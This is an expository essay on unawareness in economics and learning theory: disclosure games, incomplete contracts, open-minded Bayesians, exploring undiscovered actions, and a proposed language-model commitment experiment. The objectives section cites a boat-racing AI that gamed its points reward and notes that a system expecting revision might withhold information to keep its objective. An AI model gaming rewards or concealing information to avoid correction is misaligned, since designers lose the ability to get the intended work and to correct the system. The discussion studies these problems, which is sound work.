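Standard economic models of disclosure have a result called unraveling. Suppose a seller can keep quiet about the quality of her goods but cannot lie. Buyers who hear nothing assume the worst, so every seller whose goods are better than the worst gains by revealing their quality, and buyers end up fully informed. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021), in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, show that unraveling can fail when a buyer is unaware of some feature of the goods, because silence about that feature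 can't make him suspicious. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) similarly suggests that people who seem irrational in experiments may not have thought of actions their opponent could have taken but didn't.

Li and Schipper (2025) tested this in *Disclosure under Unawareness* with a good whose quality was 2 or 3 and that might have an extra feature. Buyers chose to buy one to four units at $4 each. The feature was useful only in the higher-quality good. If the lower-quality good had the feature, a fully informed buyer would buy one unit, for a payoff of 14. A buyer who had never heard of the feature would buy two, for a payoff of 8, so the seller should not mention it and earn $8 instead of $4. But if the good was the higher-quality one, she should mention the feature, because a buyer who knew about it would buy four units instead of three.

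As the theory predicts, information unraveled significantly less often when buyers began unaware of the feature than when they began aware of it. But the reason differed from the one in the theory. Many sellers naively mentioned the feature when they should have kept quiet, which confused buyers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people exploit unawareness skilfully, but it suggests that a new idea can lead to bad choices even when nobody is using it cleverly.

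### Contractors who speak up

*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a case in which the better-informed side volunteers a new possibility. Suppose a homeowner is hiring a contractor whose cost per unit of work could be 0.99, 1.99 or 2.99, but she has thought of only the first two. The contractor can tell her that 2.99 is also possible without revealing his own cost. She then offers a menu of contracts, each with a quantity and a payment.

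A contractor whose cost is 2.99 speaks up because otherwise she would offer him nothing worth accepting. The two cheaper types speak up as well. To hire the most expensive type she has to add a contract that pays 3 per unit. A cheaper contractor could take that contract and keep the difference, so she must pay him more to choose the one meant for him. If the added contract is for five units, each of the cheaper types gains 5. (Francetich and Schipper assume reverse Bayesianism, so the homeowner keeps the ratio between her old probabilities, and the quantities in the two original contracts stay the same.)

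If she is instead unaware only of costs lower than those she has in mind, no contractor tells her about them. Contractors with higher costs would look expensive if she knew, and a contractor with such low costs earns more while she doesn't know they are possible.

Francetich and Schipper's homeowner would have wanted to know about the possibility of high costs from the start, as Clifton's claim requires, because it lets her hire a contractor she would otherwise have lost. But she would also have wanted to know about low costs, and nobody has a reason to tell her. As Heifetz and colleagues point out, someone who is made aware of a possibility can ask why the other person mentioned it. The homeowner does ask, but with three possible costs she learns nothing from the answer, because every type of contractor would have spoken up. With more than three, some of the cheaper types may keep quiet,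 because speaking up could make her concentrate on expensive contractors and drop the contract that suited the cheaper ones.

Other models that Francetich and Schipper survey also involve selective disclosure. An insurer mentions only some of the contingencies that its customer has overlooked, and an agent who knows more than his employer about the available actions reveals only the extreme ones. One remedy, from Pram and Schipper, is for a mediator to gather the possibilities implied by several parties' reports, share them with everyone, and let people revise their reports until nobody wants to add anything. In a procurement auction, this makes everyone aware of whatever any bidder has thought of. Alice can't use this remedy during the game, because her opponent is the only other person there.

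## Incomplete contracts and unforeseen contingencies

People who sign contracts also commit themselves before they have thought of everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties probably don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

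A complete contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world, and an incomplete one leaves some of this open. Parties sometimes leave out a contingency they have thought of, because it would cost too much to write down or because no court could verify it. They also leave out contingencies that none of them has thought of, and then they are in much the same position as an updateless agent whose prior lacks a hypothesis.

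### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then learns that another print run would be profitable. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that if the contract doesn't mention a further run, the owner of the printing press has the right to decide. They call the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open a residual right of control, and treat owning something as having that right over it.

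In their model, the parties can renegotiate freely once the situation is clear, so they will agree on the extra run if it is worth more than it costs. Ownership affects how they divide the gain, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, illustrates this with a power plant next to a coal mine. Ten years into their contract, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract allows high-ash coal. The mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no cheap alternative. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose the plant's owner could spend 60 on a boiler that suits only this mine's coal and brings a gain of 100. If she expects the mine's owner to take half of that gain later, she won't buy it, because she would get back only 50.

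She could avoid this by buying the mine in advance. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for better ways of running it, because the new owner could take part of the benefit. The best arrangement depends on whose investment matters more. Hart and John Moore extended the theory to any number of assets and workers.

An updateless agent also needs some way to decide cases its plan doesn't cover. If it is closed-minded except where its plan is undefined, its later self has only the residual right to decide those cases. EA-OMU gives the later self more power by letting it also change what the plan does cover.

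### Contracts written in payoffs

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that people who can't describe future events can often do as well as if they could, provided they can foresee how much they might gain or lose.

In their simplest example, a buyer will need a good that nobody can yet describe. The right good will be worth v to her, and any other will be worth nothing. The buyer and seller agree that he will later propose a good, which she can accept for a price of v or reject and pay nothing. The seller gets paid only if he proposes the right good, so he proposes it. They can divide the expected gain with a payment when they sign.

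More generally, the contract specifies payoffs, and the parties fill in the physical details once they know what has happened. They need a way to keep each other honest. In Hart's version, the mine's manager announces that her cost is, say, 10, and the plant's owner can challenge this by claiming it is 6. If he does, she pays a large fine and must say whether she would supply coal at 8. If she would, her cost must be below 10, so she lied and he receives the fine. If she refuses, he pays a fine too. Since each can foresee this, she tells the truth and he doesn't challenge her.

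The general result depends on several assumptions:

- The parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, and they agree on these probabilities.
- Both learn what has happened, and a court can verify which actions are possible.
- They can describe a fallback in advance, such as not trading.
- They can commit themselves not to renegotiate. If they can't, a version of the result still holds when they are slightly averse to risk and can impose large penalties.
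- The best contract doesn't need to distinguish between situations that differ only in ways that don't affect anyone's preferences.

The last assumption can fail even when the parties foresee every payoff. Suppose a worker who tries hard always makes blue widgets and one who shirks always makes red ones, though nobody cares about the colour. A contract that paid only for blue widgets would pay the worker exactly when they tried hard. If nobody foresees the colours, the pay has to depend on quality, so a hard worker can lose money through bad luck.

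Unawareness of payoffs violates Maskin and Tirole's first assumption. Alice, the driver in the game of Chicken, knew that a crash would give her a payoff of -10, but she was certain that daring wouldn't cause one. To satisfy the assumption, she would have had to give a crash the total probability of all the situations that lead to one, including those she couldn't describe. If the right prior for the crazy type was 0.2, she should have given a crash a probability of 0.2 instead of zero. An agent that has never conceived of a payoff can't include it in the contract even as a number. The parties may also disagree about the probabilities if one has thought of more than the other, and afterwards they may not both understand what has happened.

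A catch-all helps if the agent can estimate how good or bad the unknown will be, as Karni and Vierø's theory allows. But the parties in Maskin and Tirole's model need to know how probable each combination of payoffs is, which they can't work out from a single average value for the unknown.

Maskin and Tirole object that economists' models assume that people can't describe the future but can calculate its expected value. They do not claim that unforeseen events are harmless in practice. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which contracts remain incomplete. According to Hart, this result requires that the parties be indifferent to risk, unable to use third parties, and always able to renegotiate. Hart later became uncomfortable with these assumptions. After eighteen years he knew of nobody who had used a mechanism like Maskin and Tirole's,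 so he concluded that people aren't fully rational. This is evidence against the theory as a description of how people write contracts, but it doesn't show that unawareness is what stops them from using such mechanisms.

### Thinking before signing

People can also choose how hard to look for what they are missing. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) models a buyer and a seller who know that their standard design may be wrong, but not how. Either can look for a fault before signing, which takes effort. Whoever finds one can't sell the discovery, because describing the better design reveals that the standard one is wrong.

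Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that would cost the buyer 50. Correcting it before signing costs nothing extra, while correcting it after delivery costs the seller 10 and so creates a gain of 40. If the buyer and seller split this gain equally, the buyer pays the seller 30.

Finding the fault before signing saves the buyer 30, but saves the buyer and seller together only 10. The buyer loses a small discount if he finds it, because the seller charges less for the standard design in the hope of profiting from a correction later. If the seller expects him to find a fault half the time, the discount is about 3, so finding one is worth about 27 to him. He therefore puts too much effort into looking, and the contract becomes more complete than it should be. He can instead search too little if late corrections are very expensive, because the seller then shares much of the benefit of his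 search.

Tirole's contracting parties can think too much before they sign, whereas agents in the commitment race that Kokotajlo describes think too little before they commit. A contract needs both signatures, so neither party can bind the other by signing first. Tirole's reason for thinking too much also doesn't apply to an agent planning alone, because nobody can charge it for changing its plan.

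### When courts excuse a promise

In 1863, an English court excused the owners of a music hall from hosting concerts after the hall burned down. In 1903, another court excused a man from paying for rooms he had hired to watch a coronation procession, after the king's illness kept it from going ahead as planned. He could still have used the rooms, but both sides had taken the procession for granted. American law similarly excuses sellers when an event makes delivery impracticable, if the contract rested on the assumption that no such event would happen. Higher costs alone are rarely enough. The House of Lords held sellers of Sudanese groundnuts to their contract even though the closure of the Suez Canal in 1956 meant they had to ship the nuts around Africa.

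Courts do not excuse people merely because a risk they accepted turned out badly, just as an open-minded agent does not refuse to pay because the coin landed heads. But courts often ask whether the parties could have foreseen the event. If they could have, the court may decide that they accepted the risk. A strict court might hold Alice to her plan because she could have thought of the crazy type before the game.

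Excusing people in this way insures them against surprises but makes it riskier to rely on their promises. The plant's owner must spend 60 on the boiler before she can gain 100. If she thinks there is an even chance that a court will excuse the mine's owner from supplying the coal, she expects to get back only 50, so she doesn't buy the boiler. The same happens when she expects him to renegotiate and take half.

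An open-minded agent's promises have the same weakness. A partner who must spend 60 to gain 100 will rely on the agent only if the agent is less than 40% likely to change its mind. Threats can be less firm and still work, since Alice could deter an ordinary opponent even if she would probably back down.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this theory to the reward functions that designers use to set AI systems' goals. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting this to make it race well. Instead, it circled targets that gave it points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such mistakes are as unavoidable as gaps in contracts, and for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, specifying objectives carefully takes effort, and current techniques can't implement some objectives.

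People cope with gaps in contracts partly because law and culture supply implied terms. A buyer of peas needn't specify that they mustn't be rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in their objectives as people do. This ability should help with contingencies that a designer overlooked but her community has already dealt with. It should help less with contingencies nobody has thought of, because there may be no settled expectations about them.

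Designers often plan to revise a reward function later, much as parties to a contract may plan to renegotiate it. But a system that expects this might withhold information to keep its current objective. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incomplete objectives cause losses even though an artificial agent has no interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would agree about the losses, but they think a conflict of interest can arise as soon as a system's stated reward differs from what people want.

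*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and calls its implications for them underexplored. *Delegation Rights* (2026) returns to residual control and asks whether a platform or its user should decide how the user's AI agent may operate the user's account. This is hard to settle in advance because interfaces are redesigned, new security risks appear and agents improve. If the platform can always block the agent, users and developers may invest too little, like the plant's owner who fears hold-up.

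Enforcement is another difficulty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that legal liability for misconduct disciplines human agents, and warns against treating AI systems as their equivalents. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that sanctions don't suit language-model agents that exist only for one task. It proposes limiting the resources each agent can use and automatically terminating any agent that exceeds its limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) also proposes governing agents through contracts, so that their good behaviour needn't depend on benevolence. These proposals mainly concern control, and a resource limit doesn't specify how an agent should respond to a possibility its designers overlooked.

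### Deals that depend on shared uncertainty

Some deals are possible only while the parties are uncertain, so waiting to avoid the problems of committing in ignorance can mean losing them. For example, an insurer won't cover a house that is already on fire. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to a future with very advanced AI, examines such deals about that future in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026).

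In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of the amount it controls. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If they agreed to share equally, each would get 5,000 units.

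The two sides together need only 200 units to match what the gamble is worth to them, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. If one side has a 90% chance of winning, the surplus is 6,016, and at 99% it is 879. Neither side can expect the odds to move in a particular direction. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it, so both should expect the surplus to shrink as they wait. A side that has won is like the agent that has seen the coin land heads. Sharing would only reduce its resources, even though a promise to share was worth making in advance.

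The main danger is that people will make enormous decisions before they understand them. Forethought distinguishes regretting the result of a fair gamble from realizing that the terms were a mistake from the start, given what was knowable at the time. Only the second would be grounds for voiding the deal. The parties could agree to cancel it if a specified future AI model judges that it was poorly conceived. Forethought also suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual share of future resources.

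This test resembles the one an open-minded agent applies to its policy, but is stricter. An idea nobody could have had when the deal was made would not be grounds for cancelling it, although it might change an open-minded agent's policy.

A voiding clause also gives the winner a reason to look for mistakes. An equal split is worthwhile for both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Suppose the United States wins and then argues that, with proper thought, everyone would have given it a 95% chance from the start. At those odds the gamble was worth about 6,300 units to it, so accepting 5,000 would have been a mistake. The judge would have to avoid finding this argument more convincing than it should be just because the United States won, much as seeing a dare can make 0.9 seem to Alice like the prior she should have had.

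An unreliable deal can still be worth making. If both sides expect the winner to get the deal cancelled half the time, each values it at about 707 guaranteed units. That is much less than 5,000, but about seven times the value of the gamble without a deal.

Forethought also proposes that each party could commit to only 20 years at a time and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But if one side has become stronger by the time they renegotiate, it can demand better terms, so both may race to become the stronger side.

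No court can make great powers keep such a deal. They might instead grow at the same pace, so that each could retaliate against small breaches, or build AI systems that enforce the terms against their own builders. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination would work, but these methods are untested. Private parties can go to court, but in most common-law countries they generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't yet exist.

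### A contract with oneself

Like someone who signs a contract, an agent that commits to a policy can later distinguish bad luck from a mistake in the original terms. But changing a contract normally requires the other party's consent, while an agent acting alone can change its policy without anyone's permission. If the mine's owner thinks of a reason to charge more, the plant's owner can still insist on the agreed price for whatever the contract covers.

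Often the others involved don't want the agent to keep its commitment either. A contract partner may go to court to enforce a promise, but Alice's opponent would be glad if she broke her resolution to dare.

Maskin and Tirole's method of eliciting the truth also needs someone else who knows the facts and gains by exposing a lie. When Alice decides that she should have given the crazy type a prior of 0.9, nobody is there to challenge her. An outside judge like the one Forethought proposes could, but Alice would have to appoint it before the game and give it the power to overrule her.

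On the other hand, an agent doesn't face a hold-up problem with itself, because a later self with the same values has no reason to demand payment for changing the plan. An agent whose choices affect nobody else can therefore revise its policy without discouraging its earlier self from investing in it. But if a partner has to spend money relying on the agent's promise, the agent has a reason to limit its own freedom to revise.

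## Learning systems that add hypotheses as they go

An agent whose choices affect nobody else breaks no promises when it revises its hypotheses, but constant revision could still stop it from learning. If a Bayesian starts by giving the true hypothesis positive probability and then only conditionalizes, its predictions will converge, with probability 1, on those of someone who knows the truth. The proof of this result assumes that the list of hypotheses never changes, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps thinking of new ones.

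### When new hypotheses crowd out the true one

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) ask in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* whether Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesians still converge on the truth once someone has stated the true hypothesis. These agents do converge if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on the agents are ordinary Bayesians, but they may not if new hypotheses keep arriving.

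In the "silent" version, the learner can give a new hypothesis any current credence. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and the learner already has the hypothesis that it does. Someone keeps proposing new hypotheses on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the learner gives each one a credence of 0.2 when it arrives. Each time, the learner's probability for tails is then at least 0.2 instead of the correct 0.1, and this can go on forever.

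Sterkenburg and de Heide show that hypotheses tailored to past data can still cause the problem when each new hypothesis takes its prior from a catch-all with a fixed probability, even though the priors must then shrink. Suppose a fair coin has landed 20 times. The hypothesis that it is fair gives that exact sequence a probability of about one in a million. Someone then adds a hypothesis on which the sequence was certain and the next toss will probably be heads. Even if its prior is only 1/1,000, its credence after taking account of the old tosses is 99.9%. Later tosses will count against it, but another hypothesis can then be tailored to the longer sequence. However small the new hypothesis's prior has to be, its credence will still be high if the sequence is long enough. Hutter's universal prior penalizes such tailoring heavily, but a person who sets priors by judgement may not penalize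 it nearly enough.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" Bayesian, which treats a new hypothesis as if it had made the same predictions about past data as the learner. The old data then don't affect the hypothesis's credence, which on arrival equals its prior. That prior still comes from a limited catch-all. Once the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner's probabilities for the next outcome converge on the true ones with probability 1. This holds for any fixed rule that determines new hypotheses and their priors from the data. Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that the learner's predictions about the whole future also converge, but they have no proof.

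The drawback is that old evidence can't support a new idea, as Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted it to. For a forward-looking food inspector, the five positive tests would not count in favour of contamination. If she gives contamination a third of the total probability, it stays at a third, and a breach of the hygiene rules is about twice as probable. One more positive test would make contamination 2.5 times as probable as a breach, so she catches up quickly if she can keep testing, but she loses the benefit of the five tests if she has to decide now.

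Tailored hypotheses are also a problem for open-minded updateless agents. When nobody responds to an agent's policy, the best policy from the perspective of time 0 is to act on the evidence as a conditionalizer would. An agent that gives a tailored hypothesis a retrospective prior of 1/1,000 will therefore act as though it were almost certainly true. The forward-looking rule would prevent this, but only by ignoring what the hypothesis implies about the past, which Macé and colleagues' definition of open-minded priors does not require.

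### Forecasters who arrive late

The forward-looking rule comes from research on combining forecasts. In each round, several "experts", which may be people or programs, make forecasts, and a learner combines them into one before everyone sees the outcome. The learner's regret towards an expert is the learner's total loss minus the expert's. In the standard method, the learner reduces each expert's weight according to that expert's losses. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome, this is the same as conditionalization, with experts in place of hypotheses. With M experts who start with equal weights, the regret towards any of them is then at most log M (using natural logarithms), even if none of the experts is right.

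Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, allow new experts to join in any round. Suppose an expert arrives in round τ as one of m newcomers. With their simplest method, the learner's regret towards that expert from its arrival until round T is at most

log m + log τ + log(1 + log T).

After a million rounds, this comes to 2.7 for an expert who was alone in the first round and 9.6 for one who arrived alone in round 1,000. If 99 others also arrived in round 1,000, it is 14.2. These totals are tiny for a million forecasts, and they don't depend on how many experts join later.

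Mourtada and Maillard give later experts lower starting weights, 1/(m × τ), so the bound for those experts is worse. If all experts start with the same weight, the bound is the logarithm of the number of experts so far, regardless of when each arrived. With one new expert per round, that bound would be 13.8 after a million rounds, so the lower starting weights give a better bound only for experts who arrive before about round 67,000. Mourtada and Maillard also have methods that do nearly as well as the best sequence of experts, with an added loss for each switch that grows with the logarithm of the round.

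These guarantees count losses only from the round in which an expert arrives. An expert who arrives in round 1,000 can't help a learner that needed the advice in round 500. Regret also compares forecasts only on the outcomes that actually occurred. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, but in the game of Chicken, a predictor would have moved differently if Alice had followed a different policy.

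### Actions the agent has yet to discover

A learner may also be unaware of some of its available actions. Halpern, Rong and Saxena study this in *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014), using Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They consider undiscovered states the easier case, because an agent that knows its actions can try them and see where they lead. For undiscovered actions, they add an "explore" action, which may reveal a new one.

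Whether the agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on how fast its chance of finding a missing action falls with each attempt. Suppose exactly one action is missing. In Halpern and colleagues' example, the chance of finding it is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The table compares this with chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on.

| Attempts | Still undiscovered, if chances fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 | Still undiscovered, if chances fall as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 |
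|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

With the faster decline, the agent has a better than even chance of never finding the action, even if it knows that the action exists and how much it pays. In general, if no single attempt is sure to succeed, the agent can learn to act nearly optimally only if its chances of success on each attempt add up to infinity. It can do so in polynomial time only if their sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. Trying moves at random from a finite set meets this condition, because the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next.

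Halpern and colleagues' algorithm explores in each state until the chances of discovery on each attempt add up to ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the risk of failure the agent will accept. With 10 states, a 5% risk and a constant 1% chance of discovery, this takes 669 attempts per state. An updateless agent could include this exploration in its policy at time 0, since it can plan to explore without knowing what it will find. But the algorithm requires the agent to know the chances of discovery, which is a strong assumption for an unaware agent. In a commitment race, each attempt also gives opponents more time to commit.

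In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) applied the model to a humanoid robot, which learned to walk forwards and backwards, sometimes in ways that resembled human walking. The robot was unaware only in a loose sense, because a programmer could in principle list every movement. Its problem was to find the useful sequences of movements. With 10 basic positions and up to 10 time steps, there would be about 11 billion sequences, most of which would make the robot fall over.

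In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019), an expert helps the agent discover both actions and features of the world. Suppose the expert advises a robot to fetch an umbrella on one occasion and to go straight to the café on another, though the two look identical to the robot. The robot infers that it is missing something and asks what differed, and the expert mentions rain. The robot then keeps the relative probabilities of its old theories about what affects what, much as reverse Bayesianism requires, and gives a tenth of the probability to theories that include rain.

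Innes and Lascarides tested the method on a coffee-fetching task with 256 combinations of state and action, and on a factory task with 774,144. In both, an agent that kept its old beliefs after a discovery learned faster than one that started again. In the coffee task, an expert who tolerated more mistakes never mentioned the umbrella, because the robot was already doing well enough. The agent's eventual shortfall is provably no larger than the expert tolerates. The proof assumes an expert who knows everything and never misleads, so it doesn't apply to Alice, whose opponent has every reason to mislead her.

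Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) return to undiscovered states in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*. When their agent reaches a new state, it starts by assuming that the state is worth the average of those it already knows. They prove that the agent's average loss per episode, compared with an agent that knew everything, shrinks towards zero. Two of the proof's assumptions are that undiscovered states are very probably worth no more than the average known state, and that any action can lead from any state to any other. Because of the second assumption, the agent very probably discovers every state within the square root of the total number of episodes, which would be the first 100 out of 10,000. It also can't get stuck, so no mistake is final. A binding commitment is useful because the agent can't get out of it, so this result is little help in deciding when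 to make one.

### Agents that abandon their model when surprised

All these learners add to the hypotheses they had, but the agents in *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) drop their whole causal model when they see something it can't explain. In the paper's example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects people to hunt the snakes and hasn't considered that they might breed them. His model predicts a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People breed cobras, some escape, and the payoff is −5. He then adopts a model that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

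The modeller describes such an agent by specifying what it would believe after every observation, including those it considers impossible. The agent doesn't know in advance what it would come to believe, so it can't plan for its change of mind. The theory also doesn't explain how the governor comes up with the idea of breeding, because the modeller has supplied the replacement beliefs.

Other agents never get the surprise that would prompt them to add a hypothesis. For example, a tribe prays before dawn every day because its members believe that the sun wouldn't rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never learn that the prayer is unnecessary. A commitment can have the same effect. If Alice commits to always daring, she won't think of the crazy type until she meets one.

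An agent may also never settle on one hypothesis. Suppose it thinks that one of two buttons pays out 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact both pay out 50% of the time. If it keeps pressing the left button, it will become convinced that the right one is better and switch. After enough presses of the right button it will switch back, and so on forever. No single result is impossible under either hypothesis, so it never has a reason to abandon both.

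Halpern, Piermont and Vierø then consider an agent that suspects its model is incomplete. Like the person in Karni and Vierø's theory who allows for "none of the above", it can't say what is missing. It gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing something its model can't explain, and gives such a discovery a value v*. The value of the action is

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (its value if nothing inexplicable happens).

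This suspicion can lead an agent to try an action that none of its models recommends, whereas an agent without it explores only to decide between models it already has. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a 20% chance of a surprise and is otherwise worth 4. If the best familiar action is worth 10 and can't surprise the agent, the unfamiliar one is better only if v* is above 34. If the best familiar action is worth only 5, v* just has to be above 9. Exploration is therefore most attractive when the known options are poor. An agent that expects surprises to be bad will avoid unfamiliar actions. The theory doesn't determine v* or the initial ξ, although the agent can revise ξ as it gains experience.

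### An experiment on commitment

None of these results concerns an agent that makes a commitment before its awareness grows. Language-model agents would be convenient for testing this, because a researcher can run the same agent repeatedly from the same starting point and can build a predictor that foresees its moves by running a copy of it first.

The agent would read the rules of a game with the payoffs of Chicken, learn only about the normal predictor, and write down its policy. The researcher would then tell it about the crazy type and what share of predictors are crazy. The predictor would show a dare to a copy of the agent, run with the same random seed, and choose its own move based on the copy's response. That response would also show how the agent treats a dare, even in runs where the predictor then swerves.

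Two shares are enough to separate the main views:

| Share of crazy predictors | Closed-minded agent | Open-minded agent (EA-OMU) | Updateful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Dares | Dares | Swerves |
| 20% | Dares | Swerves | Swerves |

A model might abandon its plan just because a message interrupted it, so a control group would get a message of the same length that introduces no new possibility. With 200 runs in each group, the experiment would usually detect a difference of 15 percentage points. To test for UE-OMU, the researcher could set the share at 20% and introduce the idea either in a neutral note before the game or in the dare itself. A UE-OMU agent would swerve only in the first case.

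An invented game would work better than Chicken, because language models' training data includes a great deal about reckless drivers. The researcher could ask separate copies of the model to list as many kinds of opponent as they can, and use only games for which the lists almost never include the crazy type. Asking the agent itself might make it aware of that type.

Telling the agent the share makes the correct choice clear but also gives the agent a fact it didn't have at time 0. On the strictest reading of Macé and colleagues' definition, the revised prior should leave that fact out. In another group, the agent would therefore learn only that crazy predictors exist and would have to set the prior itself. The researcher could then check whether the agent's choice fits the prior it reports, but not whether that prior is a good one.
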